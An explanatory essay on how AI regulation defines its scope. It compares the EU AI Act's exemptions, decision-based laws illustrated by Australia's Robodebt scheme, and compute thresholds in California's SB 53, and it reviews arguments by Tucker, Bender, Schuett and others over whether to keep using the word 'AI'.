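The EU's AI Act allows companies to argue that a system decides nothing important, but it sets conditions. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system for one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, may conclude that the system is not high-risk after all if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also do at least one of these things:

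- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the original judgment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

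The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as people's work performance or finances. Software that ranks job applicants by their likely performance therefore can't use the exemption, even if recruiters say they give its rankings little weight. UnitedHealth has defended nH Predict by saying that the tool informs decisions without making them, but that defence would not be enough to exempt a listed system that profiled patients.

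A provider that relies on Article 6(3) has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documents, overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to escape the rules. The European Commission wanted to abolish the registration duty for these systems. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, the digital-rights network EDRi points out that without registration, authorities might not have known which providers to ask.

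The European Union's 2026 amendment kept the registration duty but deleted two items from the form: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is on sale. EDRi says the reasons for the exemption will no longer be public, which slightly overstates the change, because the provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on. A researcher will be able to see that a company classed its hiring tool as "preparatory", but not why, or in which countries to look for people the tool has affected.

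The rules for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to say how many providers will exempt themselves or how many will do so wrongly. EDRi's objection about what outsiders will be able to check is convincing, but it does not show that providers will abuse the exemption.

Products such as medical devices raise a similar question, because AI inside them can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The amendment excludes AI from this category if it serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control. EDRi worries that companies will describe risky systems as optimisation tools. Another clause limits the exclusion by keeping in the category any AI system whose failure would endanger health or safety. This clause is less help to factory workers who object to being monitored too closely, because software can do that without failing.

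Companies can also avoid the duties by releasing a system early. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. EDRi says this encourages providers to release systems sooner. The exemption could also discourage them from replacing an outdated design, since a major improvement would make the new duties apply.

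### Robodebt and the scope of decision-based laws

Some laws define their scope by the decision a system is used for instead of by its technology. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) describes an early New York City law that set up a task force on the city's own "automated decision systems". The law defined these as computerised algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions", with AI as only one example. California's privacy rules on automated decision-making cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Their main duties apply when a business uses such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. Colorado's current law also defines its scope by the decision.

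Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

Averaging fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits for the other half. Her average is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, the calculation produces a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, even though she owes nothing.

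In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. Two mothers told a later royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving demands. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

The Robodebt scheme was not AI by most definitions, so nobody had to deny that it was. It falls outside the EU's definition of an AI system because people wrote its averaging rule. A similar system used by an employer on job applicants would also not meet the technical test in New York City's hiring law. The city's earlier definition would include Robodebt, which was a computerised algorithm that helped to make decisions. The scheme also fits California's description of technology that replaces human decision-making, but California's rules apply to businesses, not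 government agencies.

Under a decision-based law, an organisation may still be able to claim that people are in charge. California's rules deal with this more directly than New York City's weights do. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves every debt without looking at the file would not meet this standard, though proving what the clerk did would still require records.

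Robodebt was already unlawful under Australia's social security law and ran for years anyway, so being covered by a law on automated decisions would not have been enough to stop it. Such a law would have helped only if it gave people something they could use, such as an explanation of the calculation or a proper review before they had to pay.

### A capable model below the threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. SB 53 covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

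A common estimate of the computing used to train a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it uses. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ and be above it. The two models might be almost equally capable.

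Nobody can tell from the total alone whether the developer made the training run smaller to escape the law or because it ran out of money or good data. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and an equally dangerous model will then fall outside the law without anyone trying to avoid it.

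SB 53 counts the computing used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training, so a developer can't avoid safety duties by splitting the work into stages. The law is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model may owe much of its ability to the computing used to train the large one.

These are the results of applying each scope test to both cases:

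| Scope test | Robodebt's income averaging | Capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Outside | Inside, once it is part of a system |
| New York City's hiring law | Outside | Inside only if it plays a large enough part in hiring or promotion |
| California's automated-decision rules | Fits the definition, but the rules don't cover government | Inside only if a business uses it for significant decisions |
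| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Outside | Outside |

Income averaging involves no training, so lowering the computing threshold to any realistic level wouldn't protect benefit claimants from it. Decision-based laws have the opposite weakness. They don't apply if a criminal uses the capable model to break into a hospital's network, because nobody has made a decision about a loan or a job. Extending these laws to more kinds of decision wouldn't protect the hospital.

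A computing threshold is useful because developers can estimate how much computing they will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It also spares small companies and researchers from rules written for very large companies. These are good reasons to use computing as a first filter, but the amount of computing used doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

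The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so the model in the example would face the EU's strictest duties for such models while avoiding California's. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

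## Should researchers and lawmakers stop using the word AI?

Lawmakers can regulate software without defining AI, as the laws based on decisions and on computing power show. Some researchers want to give up the word altogether. On 17 March 2022, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Tucker (2022), the center's director, announced the decision in *Artifice and Intelligence*. She argued that "artificial intelligence" now functions mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize", which suits companies and governments that would rather people didn't ask how the technology works.

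### Why some researchers avoid the word

The center replaced the terms with four rules:

1. Be as specific as possible about what the technology is and how it works.
2. Point out what outsiders can't find out because a company or government keeps it secret.
3. Name the companies that make and spread the product.
4. Describe people as acting, never the technology. Tucker suggests "machine training", for example, because it sounds like something a person does with a machine.

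Under these rules, a writer who would have said "employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions" would instead write that employers use software *advertised as* able to label workers' emotions from images, and that the sellers treat their method as a trade secret. This wording guards against AI washing because the writer no longer vouches for the seller's claims.

Tucker's evidence that the word "AI" misleads people is weaker. She cites a 2021 brief by the FrameWorks Institute, which asked people about predictive algorithms. Respondents stressed the need for "good data" but didn't seem to realise that someone had built the algorithm. The researchers concluded that people think of such programs as a way of seeing the future. But the center still uses the word "algorithm", so its readers could keep these misconceptions even without the word "AI".

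In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) is as worried about AI's critics as about its promoters, because people who argue over whether AI is dangerous still treat it as one thing and so reinforce the idea that it is. In a passage that Downes quotes on his blog, she says the term has a "strategic vagueness". People who aren't sure what it covers assume that others know. She would rather critics studied particular techniques, where they are used and what effects they have.

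Downes also quotes her description of AI as a label for the "currently dominant" techniques that extract statistical patterns from large datasets. This definition is clearer than most, but it leaves out Deep Blue and expert systems, and other techniques may be dominant in ten years.

Bender thinks that calling unlike products "AI" helps to sell them. A fluent chatbot gives people the impression of a mind, and a company selling something unrelated, such as software that ranks job applicants, can benefit from that impression by calling its product AI too. This is plausible, but Bender cites no experiment that tests it. Researchers could let half of a group try a chatbot, then ask everyone how much they trust an applicant-ranking program, described to some as "AI" and to others as "software". If Bender is right, trying the chatbot should raise trust more when the program is called "AI".

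Bender also argues that talk of AI hides who is responsible for a decision. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a government chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender says that if those decisions need judgment, the elected officials who accept the program's output are shirking their duty.

*Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023) recommended "automation" to the US Congress as a clearer word than "AI", because it prompts people to ask what is being automated and why, how well it works, who gets hurt and who is accountable. For example, people who read "Albania has automated its choice of contractors" are more likely to ask who set the criteria than people who read "Albania has an AI minister".

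### One model, many jobs

Part of Bender's case is that the systems people call AI are all separate and "purpose-built", even if some share components. This is true of a chess program and a licence-plate reader, but not of a general-purpose language model. In her testimony, she puts machine translation and code generation in one category of automation and ChatGPT in another, even though she notes that people use ChatGPT to translate and to write code.

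Bender answers that ChatGPT has only one task, repeatedly producing a likely next word. That describes how the system runs, but not how many people's work depends on it. If a hospital, a court and a bank all use the same model, one fault can affect all three, so regulators have good reason to consider those uses together.

However, this argument supports having a name for general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act already names and covers in a separate chapter. It doesn't show that the same word should cover chatbots, spam filters and licence-plate readers.

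### Leaving the word out of a law's scope

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) makes a separate argument about only the part of a law that determines which systems it covers. A lawmaker could accept it and still say "AI" everywhere else. Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition, several based on legal principles in the EU and the United States. He rates existing definitions of AI against these requirements, along with three alternatives: defining systems by technique (how developers make them), application (what people use them for) or capability (what they can do).

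| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out systems that need no rules | No | No | Yes | No |
| Includes all systems that need rules | No | No | No | No |
| Is precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is easy to apply | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can accommodate technical progress | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

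No single alternative to the word AI covers everything that needs rules, so Schuett recommends starting from a particular risk and combining alternatives. His example is a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Supervised learning means learning from labelled examples.

Adding conditions to a law makes it more precise, but each one also gives people another way to avoid the law. If a law covers only models trained by supervised learning, a police force could switch to a face-matching model that learned from unlabelled photographs. The law would no longer apply, although the risk of a wrongful arrest might be the same. Lawmakers who want to reduce that risk should leave out the condition about supervised learning.

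Schuett's "yes" for the precision of techniques is right in some cases. A logistic regression that a computer fits to past benefit claims, each marked as honest or fraudulent, is plainly supervised learning, so a law that named supervised learning would have avoided the dispute over whether the regression is AI. Language models are harder to classify. They first learn by predicting the next word of a text, which is supervised in that the text supplies the right answer, but unsupervised in that nobody labelled the data. Developers then often refine them by reinforcement learning, so a law that named reinforcement learning to cover game-playing agents and robots could cover chatbots too.

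In a later version of the paper, Schuett called the definition of AI in the European Commission's 2021 proposal an "empty shell", because annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses largely determined what the rules covered. The final Act has no annex of techniques, so the definition matters more. The uncertainty over logistic regression is the kind of problem one would expect from his argument.

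Joanna Bryson, who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, is more satisfied with it. In 2022 she warned that restricting the definition to complex machine learning could leave systems without oversight, as Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* reports. But in *From Definition to Regulation*, Bryson (2025) calls the final Act "rock-solid". She and Schuett may disagree less than they seem to, because the Act still uses a list of applications to decide which systems face its strictest rules.

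For future systems with very general abilities, Schuett would rely more on capabilities such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections arguably has that ability, so a law based on capabilities would also need to specify how much improvement counts and how to test for it.

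### What a shared word is good for

People who keep the word "AI" often accept many of the objections to it. In *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) is uncomfortable with the term but chose to spend his time explaining what these systems can do rather than persuading people to rename them. He apologised for an earlier post that had implied everyone should do the same. He notes that fewer people understand more accurate terms, such as "large language model".

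A shared word can also connect people who would otherwise work separately. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, studied how "nanotechnology" did this. Scientists in loosely related fields used the term's promise to attract money, but funders and policymakers could then press them to consider society's needs. Rip and Voß share some of Suchman's concern because they expect scholars who study an umbrella term to strengthen it, even by deconstructing it.

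Bender's testimony is a small example of such a connection. She criticised the word "AI" at a congressional hearing on risk management of artificial intelligence. Her proposed remedies include telling people when automation is involved, making someone accountable for the output and giving people recourse. These would apply to nearly everything on her list, from bail decisions to chatbots, so she also needed a broad word and used "automation". The hearing might have happened under that name too, but "AI" probably gets more attention from politicians.

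A shared word helps only with risks that the systems have in common. If a model rejects a loan application or a chatbot misinforms a patient, the person affected needs to know that a program was involved and where to complain. But a language model may also help someone break into a computer network, which a loan model can't do. A discussion of "AI risk" that doesn't separate the two kinds of system will confuse people about both.

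### Replacements drift too

"Algorithm" is a poor substitute because it is even broader than "AI". *What we need to talk about when we talk about AI* compares an algorithm to a recipe and points out that anyone who adds two numbers uses an algorithm. Yet people also use the word to mean all of AI.

"Automated decision system" is narrower than "AI", but people who recommend such terms don't agree on what they cover. Bender's testimony groups these systems with software that only advises, such as a tool that helps an official set bail. Schuett's definition of automated decision-making excludes that tool because it requires that no human be involved. A company that wanted to avoid a rule could use Schuett's definition and have an employee approve every result.

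"Automation" is a broader term than either. Bender applies it to Uber, because Uber's software gives customers access to human labour, and it would also cover Robodebt's income averaging. This breadth is useful to someone who wants to protect benefit claimants, but not to someone counting systems that learn from data.

Specialist terms have their own problems. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue in a 2026 paper that terms such as "agent" and "language model" combine a narrow technical meaning with looser, often humanlike associations (the abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*, 2026). Experts also disagree about what should replace "AI". *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* describes a debate over the EU's AI Act in which Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face wanted regulators to classify systems by use, while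 Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI research lab, suggested the term "foundation models". If either approach determined who had to follow the law, companies would have the same reasons to dispute it as they now have to dispute the meaning of "AI".

### One claim in three forms

Suppose a benefits office announces that "AI now protects the benefits system from fraud". A reader can check almost nothing in this sentence, because it doesn't identify a program, a task or a result. Here is how the office could rewrite it, with invented details:

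| What the office names | Rewritten claim | What a reader can check | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technique | "We use logistic regression. A computer calculated the weights from 40,000 past claims." | Whether the weights came from data, and whether officials had judged those claims fairly | What happens to people with high scores |
| The function | "A program scores each new claim for likely fraud, using the claim form and payment records. Each month, staff investigate the 500 claims with the highest scores and suspend payment meanwhile." | How many of the 500 claimants are honest, and how long they wait for their money | How the program calculates the score |
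| AI, with a dated definition | "We use one AI system, which scores claims for fraud. By AI we mean any program whose rules or weights a computer derived from data (definition of 1 January 2026)." | Whether the office has other programs that meet the definition, and whether the number changes next year | How well the system works, and what happens to claimants |

Saying what a program does gives the public the most useful information about its risks. Suppose 125 of the 500 claims the program selects are fraudulent. Then 375 honest people temporarily lose their payments. If 5 percent of all claims are fraudulent, 500 claims picked at random would include about 25 frauds, so the program finds five times as many. The same comparison would work if the office replaced the regression with a neural network or rules written by its staff.

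*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) also recommends describing what people use a system to do, often along with its input and output. It acknowledges that technical descriptions may mean little to the average user. But an auditor needs to know the technique, because she can check each weight in a regression but not in a large neural network.

The function of a general-purpose model is much harder to name, because its developer can't list everything customers will do with it. The developer can describe the technique and report how the model performs on specified tests, and each customer can describe how it uses the model.

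The dated definition is the only one of the three suitable for counting AI systems over time. Given the warning by Krafft and colleagues about definitions based on human likeness, the office should choose a dated definition that describes how programs work. The AI effect needn't undermine it. Schuett notes that the effect concerns what people generally consider to be AI, and a written definition can stay the same when they change their minds. It can also stay the same under a new name, as the legal definition of AI did under the US order to say "super intelligence".

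The office could combine all three versions in a short paragraph and, following Georgetown's rules, name the company that supplied the program. A journalist could still put "AI" in the headline if the article explained what the program does.
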